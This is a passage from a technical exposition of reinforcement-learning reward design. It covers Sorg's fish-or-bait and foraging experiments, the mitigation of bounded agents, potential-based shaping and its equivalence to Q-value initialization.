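| 50,000 | 2,000 | 2,820 | 2,340 |

In each row, the best internal reward can achieve the higher of the first two returns, and the best objective reward the higher of the first and third. Up to 26,000 steps, both agents eat worms, so their returns are almost the same. Between 26,000 and 40,000 steps, one agent fishes while the other still eats worms, and the gap in return grows by 0.034 points per step. After that, both agents fish at the same rate, and the gap stays at about 480.

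Sorg measured a gap of about 450, which is close to this estimate. The main error is probably in the worm income, because random actions sometimes prevent the agent from eating or move it away from the worms. Allowing for this reduces b to about 0.035. The estimated learning times stay the same, but the fishing rate falls to 0.066 and the estimated gap to about 420.

### Why the best reward punishes fish

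The best internal reward changes twice as the lifetime increases:

| Lifetime | Internal reward for a worm | Internal reward for a fish |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 12,000 | small and positive | zero |
| About 12,000 to 25,000 | large and positive | large and negative |
| 26,000 and above | large and negative | large and positive |

In the shortest lives, the agent has no time to learn to fish. The reward for a fish hardly matters because the agent almost never catches one, and a small reward for worms is enough to keep it at the worm corner.

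In lives of 12,000 to 25,000 steps, the agent has enough time to learn to fish but not enough to benefit from it. In the estimate above, an agent that lives for 20,000 steps gets 800 points from worms. If it learns to fish, it has only 8,000 steps left to use the skill and gets about 590 points in total. The designer always values a fish more than a worm, but would rather this agent never tried to fish. The best internal reward therefore punishes the agent for eating fish, which stops it from learning a skill it has too little time to use. An agent that lived longer than the designer expected would keep avoiding fish.

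Punishing fish is the clearest reversal of the designer's preferences, but the gain from it is small. In this range of lifetimes, an agent with the best shifted objective reward also eats mostly worms, and its return is only slightly lower. A reward that punishes fish does at least as well as any other reward tested, but the punishment may not have to be large, because many different rewards could keep an agent at the worm corner.

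The large gain comes in lives of 26,000 steps or more. In these lives, the best internal reward is highest for eating fish, as is the designer's. But it heavily punishes the agent for eating a worm, which the designer counts as slightly better than nothing. Sorg explains that this penalty keeps the agent from being distracted while it learns to fish.

Shifting the objective reward by a constant cannot remove this distraction. Suppose c = −0.05 and the agent is carrying a worm through a cell for the first time. If it walks on, it receives −0.05, and the entry for that move falls from 0 to −0.005. If it eats the worm, it receives −0.01, and the entry for eating falls only to −0.001. Once the agent has tried every action in that cell, eating has the highest entry. On later visits, the agent will eat its worm until the entry for eating has fallen as far as the others, unless the value of eating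 fish has propagated back to that cell by then.

A different constant would not help because it changes both rewards by the same amount, so eating the worm always brings 0.04 more than walking on. Choosing the internal reward freely can reverse the order. For example, with a reward of −0.5 for a worm and −0.05 for being famished, the first accidental meal lowers the entry for eating to −0.05. Even before it has caught a fish, the agent then has a reason to keep the worm and walk on.

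The best shifted objective reward also changes with the lifetime, but only slightly. Its value for eating a worm is a little above zero for lifetimes up to about 40,000 steps and a little below zero for longer ones. The sign changes at c = −0.04, where the agent stops settling for worms and begins to explore. Sorg points out that this change would not affect the behaviour that Q-learning eventually reaches. It matters here because these agents do not live long enough to reach that behaviour.

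Singh and colleagues observed in 2009 that the best reward need not be directly related to fitness. The fish-or-bait experiment adds a case in which the order of the two foods in the best reward reverses and then reverses back, even though the designer's preference between them doesn't change.

### The effect of random actions

The lifetime at which the best internal reward switches to fish also depends on the exploration rate, ε. Sorg repeated the search with other values of ε up to 0.5 and found that the switch came later as ε increased. More random actions make fishing harder because the agent can eat its bait by accident.

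One in six random actions is to eat. With ε = 0.1, an agent carrying a worm therefore has a 1 in 60 chance of eating it by accident at each step. At one fish every 13.5 steps, the agent carries a worm for roughly seven steps on each trip. The chance that a random action spoils the trip is then about

1 − (59/60)⁷ ≈ 11 per cent

With ε = 0.5, the chance at each step is 1 in 12, and about 46 per cent of seven-step trips fail. Random moves also make the journey longer, so if seven cells separate the agent from the fish, the failure rate would be roughly 70 per cent.

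An agent that eats worms loses much less from a random action. At worst, it steps away from the worm corner and has to step back, whereas a fishing agent can lose its bait and have to start the trip again. A higher ε therefore reduces the income from fishing by a larger proportion than the income from worms. Rearranging the break-even equation shows how this affects the switch:

L = t/(1 − b/f)

With the estimated rates, fishing yields 1.86 times as much per step as eating worms, so it is better only if the agent lives at least 2.17 times as long as it takes to learn. If random actions reduced this ratio to 1.5, the agent would have to live three times as long as it takes to learn. The switch would then move from 26,000 steps to 36,000, even if learning took no longer. Learning probably does take longer with random actions, because the agent reaches the fish with its worm less often.

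The exploration rate is a setting of the agent, not part of the designer's preferences. Two designers with the same preferences, the same world, and agents that live for slightly more than 26,000 steps could still need different rewards if their agents explore at different rates. The designer whose agent takes more random actions would do better to reward it for eating worms.

### How far the result extends

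The experiment disproves the rule that a learner always does best with the designer's objective as its reward, and the rule still fails when the objective is shifted by the best constant. As a single counterexample, it does not show how common such cases are. Fish-or-bait has an easy food of low value and a difficult food of high value, and the result depends on the exact numbers. If a fish were worth 0.5 instead of 1.0, fishing would earn about 0.037 per step by the estimate above. Worms would be the better choice at every lifetime, although the designer would still value a fish more than 12 times as much as a worm. If a fish were worth 10, fishing would become the better choice at a lifetime of about 12,700 steps, almost as soon as the agent could learn to fish, and the range of lifetimes in which punishing fish helps would nearly disappear.

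The agent also has only one kind of limit, which is too little time to learn. An agent with plenty of experience but a short planning depth needs different rewards.

Sorg's main comparison uses a single learning rate and a single exploration rate, so the objective reward might have done better with different ones. In their box experiment, Singh and colleagues tuned both rates for each reward, as in the hungry-thirsty experiment, and the best internal reward still outperformed the objective reward, even when the boxes contained food throughout the agent's life. This makes poor settings a less likely explanation for the fish-or-bait gap, although the box experiment used a different environment.

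A more practical objection is that a designer who can run this search does not need a new reward. Simulating one life of 50,000 steps for each of the 59,319 rewards would take about 3 billion steps. With that much simulation, the designer could train a single Q-learner until it fished reliably and copy its table into the real agent, which would then fish from its first step. At the estimated rate, it would catch about 3,700 fish in 50,000 steps, compared with about 2,800 for an agent that starts untrained with the best internal reward.

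Copying the table works because the worms and the fish are in the same places in every life. Copying would have failed in most lives of the hungry-thirsty experiment, where the food and water change corners between lives. Fish-or-bait isolates the effect of the reward, but the hungry-thirsty experiment gives a better reason to search for a reward.

A reward that wins a large search also needs a second test. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched for rewards that would help neural-network agents in small grid worlds with keys, doors and boxes. Each reward combined four drives, such as seeing a new view or picking up an object, and had 12 adjustable numbers. One search used CMA-ES, which repeatedly draws a group of candidates and concentrates the next draw near the best ones. During the search, each candidate's score was its average success rate over three training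 runs on each of two tasks.

Metoyer then tested the three best candidates from this search on ten new runs per task, and all three did worse. The best score fell from 0.707 to 0.587. The three best candidates from a random search, however, did slightly better on their new runs than before. After seeing the results, Metoyer attributed the fall to a winner's curse, because the CMA-ES search had favoured candidates that were partly lucky.

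Luck affects Sorg's averages over 200 lives much less than it would affect averages over a few runs, and chance is unlikely to explain a lasting gap of 450 points. The small advantage at lifetimes below 26,000 steps is less certain, because picking the highest of 59,319 noisy averages could produce it even if the best shifted reward were equally good.

New runs in the same world cannot reveal every weakness in a reward. Metoyer also trained agents with the winning CMA-ES reward in a version of one task that had an extra action. This action instantly satisfied all four drives, so the agent earned reward without making progress on the task. The average success rate fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the rate for agents trained on the task's own reward. The search could not detect this weakness because the extra action did not exist during the search. Sorg's search likewise compares rewards only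 for a world in which the agent can only walk, carry worms and eat.

Researchers still use exhaustive search in worlds of this size. *Exploration Through Introspection* (2026) tested 312,130 rewards in each of two environments, with 300 simulated lives per reward, or more than 93 million lives per environment. Some of the agents had a simulated sense of pain. Larger tasks need more efficient searches, but the methods compared in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* still evaluate a reward by training a policy with it in a simulator.

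## Which limits a reward can offset

The agent in the fish-or-bait experiment had limited time to learn. Other agents have plenty of time but still perform badly because they plan too few steps ahead, cannot see something important, or have a model that makes false assumptions. Sorg tested these limits in four more experiments. In each one, a better internal reward recovered part of the performance lost to the agent's limits, an effect called mitigation. A comparison of four agents shows how much a reward can recover.

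### Four agents

Suppose a designer chooses both the reward and the rest of the agent, including its learning method, its settings and its planning depth. The designer's computer can run only some agents. With no limits on computation, the designer could choose any rule at all for turning histories into actions. This gives four cases:

| | Best agent the computer can run | Best agent without limits |
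|---|---|---|
| **Objective reward** | A | B |
| **Best internal reward** | C | D |

Each letter stands for the expected objective return of the best agent of that kind. The following relations hold:

- A ≤ B and C ≤ D, because a designer without limits could still choose any agent that the computer can run.
- A ≤ C and B ≤ D, because the reward search set includes the objective reward.
- B = D, because the agents without limits include one that follows the best possible rule for the objective return. No reward can improve on that rule.

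Together, these give A ≤ C ≤ B. The designer loses B − A because of the agent's limits, and a better reward recovers C − A, which cannot exceed that loss. As the computer becomes more powerful, A approaches B and there is less to recover, until an unlimited agent gains nothing from a different reward.

With a planning depth of 1, the robot in the three-cell corridor docks about 171 times with the objective reward and 300 times with the bonus, while the best possible robot docks 400 times. The bonus recovers about 129 of the 229 lost dockings. With a planning depth of 2, the bonus recovers all the lost dockings.

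Sorg and colleagues first made this comparison in 2010, with six kinds of agent instead of four. They conjectured that an unlimited agent gains nothing. In the simpler version in Sorg's dissertation, this follows from the definitions.

The definitions do not show that C is ever higher than A, so that has to be tested. Sorg's experiments test it by changing only the agent's reward. The experiments do not include a search for the best agent the computer could run, so some of the gains might shrink if the designer also improved the agent's other settings.

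### The best program for a given machine

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) had already defined the best agent for a limited machine without mentioning internal rewards. The paper starts from perfect rationality, which means always taking the action with the highest expected utility given what the agent has perceived. No chess program on a personal computer can meet this standard under tournament rules, because a program that searched every line to the end of the game would find the right move but lose on time.

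They therefore compare programs instead of actions. For a machine M and a set of environments **E**, the bounded-optimal program is

l* = arg max V(l, M, **E**)

where l ranges over all programs that M can run, and V is the expected utility of what happens when M runs l. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold about 67 million bits, so it has a finite, though enormous, number of possible programs. At least one of them will have the best expected results in tournament chess.

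One of their examples is a machine that has to sort each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose it can use a procedure that takes five seconds and has an expected value of 0.5, or one that takes seven seconds and has an expected value of 0.7. If letters arrive every six seconds, the best program uses the five-second procedure. A faster machine might need a different program even if the designer's goal stayed the same.

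Russell and Subramanian treat utility as external to the agent. The designer uses it to judge the program, but the program need not represent it or maximise anything. Agent C in the table must maximise a reward, so the bounded-optimal program is at least as good as C and might be better. Sorg argues that this requirement does not reduce performance in principle, because a suitable reward can make a planner follow any rule for choosing actions. This claim is also the answer to the main objection to reward design.

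### Can a poor maximiser benefit from a different reward?

The argument for giving an agent a different reward has four premises:

1. Every agent that a designer can build has limits.
2. In some environments, these limits lower the objective return that the agent gets with the objective reward.
3. The harm done by the limits depends on the reward, so the same agent can get a higher objective return with a different one.
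4. The designer can find such a reward at an acceptable cost.

Few would dispute that every agent has limits. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines a bounded agent as one with a finite number of internal states, where a state includes everything the agent stores. All agents that run on real computers fit this definition. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) adds that an agent inside its environment always has less capacity than the environment. Neither point shows that the limits matter for a particular task. For example, a robot that plans only three steps ahead is bounded, but this limit doesn't hurt its performance in a corridor with three cells.

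The objection is that an agent that is poor at maximising one reward will generally be poor at maximising others. Sorg accepts that this is often true, but some rewards are far easier to maximise than others. Suppose the designer wants the agent to follow a policy π. The designer can use the reward

R(s, a) = 0 if a is the action that π chooses in state s, and −1 otherwise.

A planner that looks one step ahead maximises this reward even if its model is completely wrong. In the corridor, with a reward of 0 for going right and −1 for going left, the robot with planning depth 1 would dock 400 times, as often as the best possible robot.

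Sorg also proves a more general result for planners with unlimited depth and a fixed model T. Suppose the designer wants the planner to give each action a in each state s the score W(s, a). The reward

R(s, a) = W(s, a) − γ·Σ T(s′ | s, a)·max W(s′, b)

produces exactly these scores. When the planner evaluates an action, it adds the discounted value of what its model predicts will come next. The reward has already subtracted that amount, so any errors in the model cancel out.

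These results show that a suitable reward exists, but they would seldom help a designer directly, because anyone who could write down such a reward would already know what the agent should do in every state. Computing the reward would then replace the agent's own computation, usually on the same computer. Sorg acknowledges that a designer could move all of an agent's computation into its reward in this way, and that the dissertation does not count the computation that rewards require. Reward design is more useful when a short formula corrects the agent's main error and the agent works out the rest.

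Some rewards are also harder to learn from than others in ordinary tasks. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, analysed 155 environments, including Atari games and small grid worlds. In 104 of them, an agent could act optimally by choosing the action that would lead to the highest return if it acted randomly afterwards. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of these 104 environments, but only 15 of the other 51.

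Laidlaw and colleagues generalised this property into the "effective horizon", roughly the number of steps an algorithm must search exhaustively before random play is a good enough guide to the rest. The effective horizon depends on both the reward and the environment, and it predicted how changes to the reward would affect learning.

The agent also doesn't need to be good at maximising its new reward, contrary to the objection's assumption. The designer counts only the objective return, so an agent that pursues the new reward poorly can still earn a higher objective return than before.

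### Looking too few steps ahead

Sorg's first experiment uses a simulated bird in a 3-by-3 grid. Walls divide the grid into three horizontal corridors, which are open on the left and closed on the right. There is always one worm, at the closed end of a corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the closed end of a different corridor. The bird can see the whole grid, and its moves never fail.

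The objective reward is 1 for each worm and 0 otherwise. The objective return is the average reward per step over a very long run, so learning speed hardly matters. The bird learns a model by counting and plans to a fixed depth, which Sorg varied from 0 to 9. It never needs a depth of more than 8, because in the worst case the worm is six moves away, eating it takes one more action, and the reward arrives one step later.

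When the worm is beyond its planning range, the bird chooses actions at random, like the robot in the corridor. Suppose the bird plans seven steps ahead and has just eaten a worm in the top corridor, and the next worm appears in the bottom one. The bird's plan ends one step short of the reward. Only one of its five actions takes it out of the dead end, so it needs five attempts on average to leave.

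Sorg added a recency feature to the reward. A reward feature is a measurable quantity that the designer multiplies by a weight and adds to the internal reward. The recency feature is

1 − 1/c

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took this action in this situation. It is 0 for an action that the bird took one step ago, 0.5 after two steps and 0.9 after ten. If the bird bumps into a wall, it gets less reward for doing so again than for trying something else. It therefore explores systematically instead of wandering at random.

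For each planning depth, Sorg searched for the best weights on eating and recency using runs of 10,000 steps, then evaluated the result over 200 runs of 200,000 steps. At depth 0, the reward made no difference because the bird did not plan. At depths of 8 and 9, the objective reward already led to optimal behaviour. The chosen weights helped most at depths in between, where the bird could plan far enough ahead to use the recency reward but often not far enough to reach the worm's reward.

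At some planning depths, the best reward helped at least as much as planning two steps further. Those two steps multiply the number of action sequences in an exhaustive search by 25, whereas the recency feature requires only a record of when the bird last took each action.

An agent that plans one step too few can lose all of its reward. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), which studies agents built on language models, constructs an environment where the agent repeatedly chooses between a good path and a decoy. Neither path gives any reward for the first k steps, and only the good path gives one on the next step. A planner that looks k steps ahead and relies on a misleading score for the first step chooses the decoy every time and earns nothing, while a planner that looks one step further collects every reward. The first planner would do just as well if its score slightly favoured the good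 path.

### Food the agent cannot see

In the second experiment, the bird can see the worm only when they are in the same cell. It now plans to unlimited depth, but its state includes only its position, whether it is hungry and whether it has found the worm, so it has no record of which corridors it has checked.

The table shows the average objective reward per step in this experiment and the two that follow.

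| | Unseen food | Dark room | Windy world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.0060 | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Objective reward | 0.0000086 | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best internal reward | 0.0745 | 0.0895 | 0.0806 |
| Comparison agent | 0.1153 | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

With the objective reward, the bird ate fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps, about 700 times fewer than a bird acting at random. Sorg reports that the bird tended to get stuck exploring the same place. Its method of counting probably explains why. Once the bird has found a worm in one corridor, its model predicts some chance of finding another there on every visit, although no new worm can appear there until the bird has eaten one in another corridor. Each failure lowers the estimate but never brings it to zero, and the bird has never found a worm anywhere else.

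The best internal reward had a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on recency. The recency weight has to be large to outweigh the model's false prediction of food nearby. With this reward, the bird ate a worm about every 13 steps, even though its model still could not predict where the worms were.

The comparison agent in this experiment tracks where the worm could be and uses that information to plan. It ate a worm every 8.7 steps, the rate a bird would achieve by always going to the nearest corridor that might contain one. The recency reward therefore recovered about 65 per cent of the loss.

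The reward could make up for the missing memory because its feature stores when the bird last took each action in each situation. This is less information than the comparison agent uses, and the bird does not have to include it in its plans. But a fair comparison of resources would count this memory as part of the agent.

The recency reward also produces behaviour that an agent with better memory would avoid. The comparison agent goes straight to places where the worm might be, while the bird keeps returning to actions it has not tried for a while. The bird never settles into a fixed routine, because its model can never predict where the next worm will be. Most earlier work on exploration rewards aimed to make agents converge quickly on good behaviour, as Sorg and colleagues point out, but this agent does better if it keeps exploring forever.

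### A dark room

The third experiment tests an agent whose model makes a false assumption. The worm is in the top right or bottom right corner, and after the agent eats it, a new one appears in the other corner. The shortest route between the corners passes through a dark room of two cells. The agent can see the worm from anywhere, but inside the room it cannot tell which cell it is in. Each move fails with probability 0.1, in which case the agent moves in a random direction.

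The agent's model treats the two dark cells as one place, so it predicts that an agent leaving the room will sometimes come out at the far end, even if it has only just entered. With the objective reward, the agent repeatedly went in and came out on the same side.

Sorg added a model-error feature to discourage the agent from going where its predictions fail. For each outcome to which the model gives probability p, the error is 1 − p if the outcome happens and −p if it does not. The feature keeps a running average of these errors:

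average ← average + 0.1·(error − average)

It then squares this average and takes the mean over the three things the model predicts, which are the agent's location, the worm's location and whether the agent is hungry.

Averaging the errors before squaring them keeps ordinary chance from adding much to the feature. If a move works 90 per cent of the time and the model gives it a probability of 0.9, the error is 0.1 nine times out of ten and −0.9 once, so the average stays close to zero. In the dark room, the errors do not cancel. Suppose the model keeps giving equal odds to both exits, and the agent leaves through the exit it entered by ten times in a row. The average error for that exit rises to 0.33. If the other two predictions are correct, the feature is about 0.035.

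The best reward gave this feature a weight of −0.963, so leaving the room would reduce the agent's reward by about 0.034. Eating a worm had a weight of 0.267, so the penalty is about an eighth of the reward for eating one.

An agent that avoids everything it models badly would avoid everything at first, because it starts with a poor model. Sorg therefore included a novelty feature, the average of 1/(n + 1) over the same three predictions, where n is the number of times the agent has taken the action in circumstances that the model treats as the same. The feature starts at 1 and falls to 0.01 after 99 tries. Its weight was only 0.047, but it encouraged the agent to start building a model. Other researchers had already derived similar bonuses from theories of efficient learning.

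With all three features, the agent learned to walk around the dark room. Its average return was 0.0895, compared with 0.0138 under the objective reward. The comparison agent, which takes the best route that avoids the room, earned 0.0903.

Sorg notes that a truly optimal agent would probably go through the room. It could remember which side it came in from and keep moving towards the other side. The reward leads the agent to choose a longer route that its model can handle, but it does not repair the model or teach the agent to cross the room. If the room were the only way to the food, a strong enough penalty could keep the agent from eating at all.

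### A windy world

In the fourth experiment, the same agent faces a different obstacle, a large fan in the bottom middle cell that always blows away from the worm. When the agent is in that cell, its move fails with probability 0.95 and the wind pushes it back.

The agent's model assumes that the agent's next location does not depend on where the worm is. The worm has two possible locations, so the wind has pushed the agent in different directions. The model mixes these cases and does not predict that the wind will always blow against the agent. With the objective reward, the agent kept trying to push past the fan.

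The same three reward features led the agent to take the longer route. Its return rose from 0.0335 to 0.0806, close to the 0.0826 of the best agent that avoids the fan. The longer route is more efficient in this world, so the reward moved the agent closer to optimal behaviour.

Sorg then tested whether one reward could work in both worlds:

| Source of the weights | Eating | Model error | Novelty | Return in dark room | Return in windy world |
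|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search in dark room | 0.267 | −0.963 | 0.047 | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Search in windy world | 0.219 | −0.975 | 0.048 | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Rounded by hand | 0.25 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |

All three rewards, including the one with rounded weights, worked well in both worlds. The features describe the agent's own experience rather than dark rooms or fans, so a designer can use them without knowing in advance where the model will fail. However, the two worlds are similar, since in each the agent's model fails in one small area and there is a reasonable way around it. Sorg describes the result as small and preliminary.

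### When to reward ignorance and when to punish it

The dark-room reward encourages the agent to try unfamiliar actions but punishes it for going where its model is wrong. These aims are compatible because they apply to different kinds of error. More experience will correct an error that comes from a lack of data, but not the error in the dark room, where the model can't represent the difference between the two cells.

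The right sign for the weight on model error also depends on the environment. In *Strong Mitigation* (2012), Bratman, Singh and colleagues included the model-error feature in several larger foraging worlds. A positive weight encourages the agent to explore places it models badly, which is useful if it can learn to model them, while a negative weight encourages it to avoid dark rooms.

An agent that cannot gather new data has another reason to avoid the unknown. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. Its model may predict high rewards for actions that the data hardly cover, and the agent has no chance to check. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common remedy, which is to replace the reward r with

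r − λ·u

where u measures the model's uncertainty about an action and λ sets the size of the penalty. Methods such as MOPO, from 2020, estimate u by training several models on the same data and measuring how much they disagree. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with learning from live experience, where the standard strategy is to raise the estimated value of uncertain actions so that the agent tries them.

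An agent that can adapt after training may not need the uncertainty penalty. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with a choice between two slot machines in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. The recorded data covered only the first machine, which paid out half the time. With a large enough penalty, an agent always chose that machine, even when the second one was better. Ni and colleagues trained another agent to consider many possible payout rates for the second machine and to remember its own results. This agent tried the second machine briefly, then kept to the better of the two. It did slightly worse than the penalised agent when the second machine was bad and much better when it was good.

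They then tested a full-scale version of this method on 33 datasets. Without any uncertainty penalty, it performed about as well as the leading methods that use one, and it set new records on seven datasets. This fits the four-way comparison. The penalty helps an agent that cannot adapt to what it finds more than one that can.

### Limits that remain

A reward can help only if the agent can use it, and the bird with planning depth 0 could not. Sorg and colleagues found a less extreme case in a fifth experiment, with a simulated two-part arm called the acrobot. The agent applies torque at one joint and has to swing the tip of the arm above a line in as few steps as possible. It uses Q-learning, but the arm's angles and speeds can take too many values for a table, so the agent divides each into k intervals and learns from the intervals instead of the exact values.

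The objective reward was −1 per step. Sorg and colleagues searched for a better reward based on the height of the arm's tip, and the best one was roughly the height minus 0.1. It helped at every resolution they tested except the coarsest, k = 2, where the agent's description of the arm was too crude for it to use the height information. At many of the other resolutions, improving the reward helped more than choosing a better k.

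### Counting the cost of the search

Bratman and colleagues call mitigation weak if a better reward exists, however hard it is to find. They call it strong if the designer does better by using part of a fixed computing budget to improve the reward than by using all of it to plan with the objective reward.

An experiment tested this with an agent that adjusts its own reward weights while it acts. It used a larger version of the bird's three corridors and planning depths from 3 to 11. With less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision, the agent did better to plan fewer steps and spend the remaining time improving its reward. With more time, deeper planning with the objective reward was better. At depth 11, the conventional planner acted optimally.

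Bratman and colleagues also found strong mitigation in Othello against a fixed opponent. Adjusting the reward nearly doubled the time needed for each move at the largest search settings. But given the same time per move, an agent that searched less and improved its reward played better than one that used all its time to search with the objective reward. The agents played 30,000 games in each trial, so they had a long time to benefit from a better reward.

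## Shaping rewards and exploration bonuses

In the foraging experiments, Sorg chose the reward features by intuition and found their weights by search. Two other kinds of internal reward have proven guarantees. Potential-based shaping adds rewards that leave the optimal behaviour unchanged. An exploration bonus of the right size limits how many steps an agent spends acting badly while it learns. Each proof assumes that the agent is unlimited in at least one respect, so the designer of a bounded agent has to work out how much of the guarantee still applies.

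### The bicycle that rode in circles

The word "shaping" comes from behavioural psychology, where a trainer teaches an animal a hard task through a series of easier ones. In reinforcement learning, designers usually shape behaviour by adding rewards for progress. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They gave it a small reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it collected reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

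Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell solved this problem in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. In lecture slides on their paper, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a bicycle on a line of four positions, with the goal just past the last one. Every move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 to every move towards the goal, a move forward earns 2 and a move back still earns −1. Riding back and forth then earns 1 point every two moves, which eventually adds up to more than the reward for reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 from every move back fixes this, because a move forward and a move back then total −2, as they did without the bonus.

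In the general version, the designer attaches a number Φ(s), called the potential, to each state s. The reward for moving from s to s′ then includes the extra amount

F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's example, γ is 1 and the potentials of the four positions are 0, 3, 6 and 9.

These extra rewards cancel along any path. Over three steps from a state s₀, their discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

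Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so after n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left. In an endless run with discounting, the first term goes to zero. In a run that ends, it is zero if the final state has zero potential. In both cases, shaping changes the return of every policy from s₀ by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies stays the same.

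Ng and his co-authors also proved that any other change to the reward, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can make a worse policy optimal in some environments. A designer who knows nothing about the environment therefore has no other safe way to change the reward.

In the corridor with the charging dock, a plain bonus of 0.1 for entering cell 3 helped the planners with depths 1 and 2, but it made the planner with depth 3 step back and forth forever. If the designer instead gives cell 3 a potential of 0.1 and every other state a potential of zero, entering cell 3 earns 0.099 and leaving it loses 0.1. From cell 3, docking at once is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Stepping back, returning and then docking is worth −0.1 + 0.098 + 0.882 = 0.88, so the robot docks. Over 1,200 steps, the planners with depths 1, 2 and 3 dock about 300, 400 and 400 times, as often as each did under the better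 of the two earlier rewards.

The ideal potential is V*(s), the return that the best policy would get from state s. With this potential, the best action in every state has an expected shaped reward of zero and every other action has a negative one, so even a planner that looks only one step ahead acts optimally. But a designer who knows V* has already solved the task, so Ng and his co-authors used estimates. In one of their grids, each step gave a reward of −1 and a move succeeded 80 per cent of the time. They set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, so a cell eight moves away had a potential of −10.

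### Shaping as a choice of starting values

A Q-learner with a limited lifetime may never reach the optimal policy that shaping preserves, so we need to know how shaping affects its learning. Wiewiora studied this in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) by comparing two Q-learners: one that receives shaping rewards, and one that receives none but starts with each table entry Q(s, a) higher by the potential Φ(s).

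Suppose the potential is 0.5 in cell 2 of the corridor and 0.8 in cell 3, and the robot goes right from cell 2 for the first time. With shaping and a table of zeros, the bracket in the Q-learning update is 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.292, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the entry rises by 0.0292. Without shaping, but with the table initialized to the potentials, the entry starts at 0.5 and the best entry in cell 3 is 0.8. The update moves the entry a tenth of the way from 0.5 to 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792, so it also rises by 0.0292.

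Wiewiora proved that the changes match at every later step too, as long as the two learners have the same experiences. Their tables then always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in state s. Agents that choose by comparing the actions in a state therefore behave identically. This includes agents that usually take the best-looking action and sometimes a random one, like those in fish-or-bait. For an agent with a table, Wiewiora advises changing the starting values instead of the reward.

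The shifted objective reward in fish-or-bait is a special case of potential-based shaping. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that adding a constant c to every reward is the same as using the constant potential c/(γ − 1). For c = −0.05 and γ = 0.99, this potential is 5, which matches the starting value worked out earlier. If the potential changes during learning, shaping is no longer equivalent to changing the starting values, but the optimal policy stays the same.

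Shaping can also slow learning badly. Wiewiora warns that an agent whose value estimates start below the true values may take time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal even once. If the estimates start optimistic and the environment is deterministic, the time grows only polynomially. The theorem of Ng and his co-authors covers both cases because it concerns only which policy is optimal, not how long the agent takes to learn it. A bad potential could therefore slow learning so much that a short-lived agent never finds a goal, even though the theorem still holds.

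### A bonus for carrying bait

In fish-or-bait, an agent has to carry a worm to the fish without eating it, so a bonus for carrying a worm seems a natural way to help. Sorg did not test such a bonus, so the argument that follows is based on the learning rule rather than on experiments.

A plain bonus would recreate the problem in the bicycle example. If every step with a worm in hand earned 0.3, an agent that kept its worm forever would have a discounted return of 30. An agent that fished would carry a worm only about half the time, and at the fishing rate estimated earlier, its return would be about 23, including the reward from the fish.

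Shaping avoids this. Suppose the potential is k whenever the agent carries a worm and zero otherwise. By Wiewiora's result, this is the same as starting every entry for a worm-carrying state at k and all other entries at zero. If the agent has learned nothing else yet, its first try of each action has these effects:

| Action while carrying a worm | New entry | With k = 0.5 | With k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
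| Eat the worm | 0.9k + 0.004 | 0.454 | 4.504 |
| Walk on | 0.9k + 0.099k | 0.4995 | 4.995 |
| Eat a fish | 0.9k + 0.1 | 0.55 | 4.6 |

With k = 0.5, the order is right, and the agent has a reason to keep its worm before it has ever caught a fish. Adding a constant to the objective reward could not achieve this.

The difficulty arises at the worm corner, where an agent that eats a worm at every step builds up an entry of nearly 4. With k = 0.5, the entry for picking up a worm is at most 0.495 until the agent has learned to fish, so the agent would soon stop picking up worms. For that entry to match the one for eating, k would have to be slightly more than 4. But with k = 5, the agent would at first rather keep its worm than exchange it for a fish.

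A more detailed potential, with different values for different cells, could overcome both problems, but the designer would need to know roughly what each cell is worth to an agent that can fish. Sorg's best reward for long lives doesn't require this knowledge. It applies a permanent penalty for eating a worm, wherever the agent does it. The effect of a starting value fades as the agent updates its table, so the agent has to discover fishing before the effect is gone.

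### Where shaping cannot help

The cancellation along a path holds in any model of the environment, including a wrong one. A planner with unlimited depth adds up rewards along the paths that its model predicts, so any fixed potential changes the total reward of every plan from the current state by the same amount. The planner therefore makes the same choice as it would without the potential.

Sorg's agents in the unseen-food, dark-room and windy-world experiments were planners of this kind, so no potential-based shaping over the states they planned with could have helped them. They would have kept pushing against the fan or re-entering the dark room. The recency and model-error features helped because they changed which behaviour looked best to the agent. The shaping theorem shows that potential-based shaping cannot change this.

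Shaping does affect behaviour when planning depth is limited. The planner sums rewards over only d steps, so the term γᵈΦ(s_d) remains in the total, and it depends on where the plan ends. The planner therefore acts as if it had summed the objective rewards along each path and then added a score for the last state.

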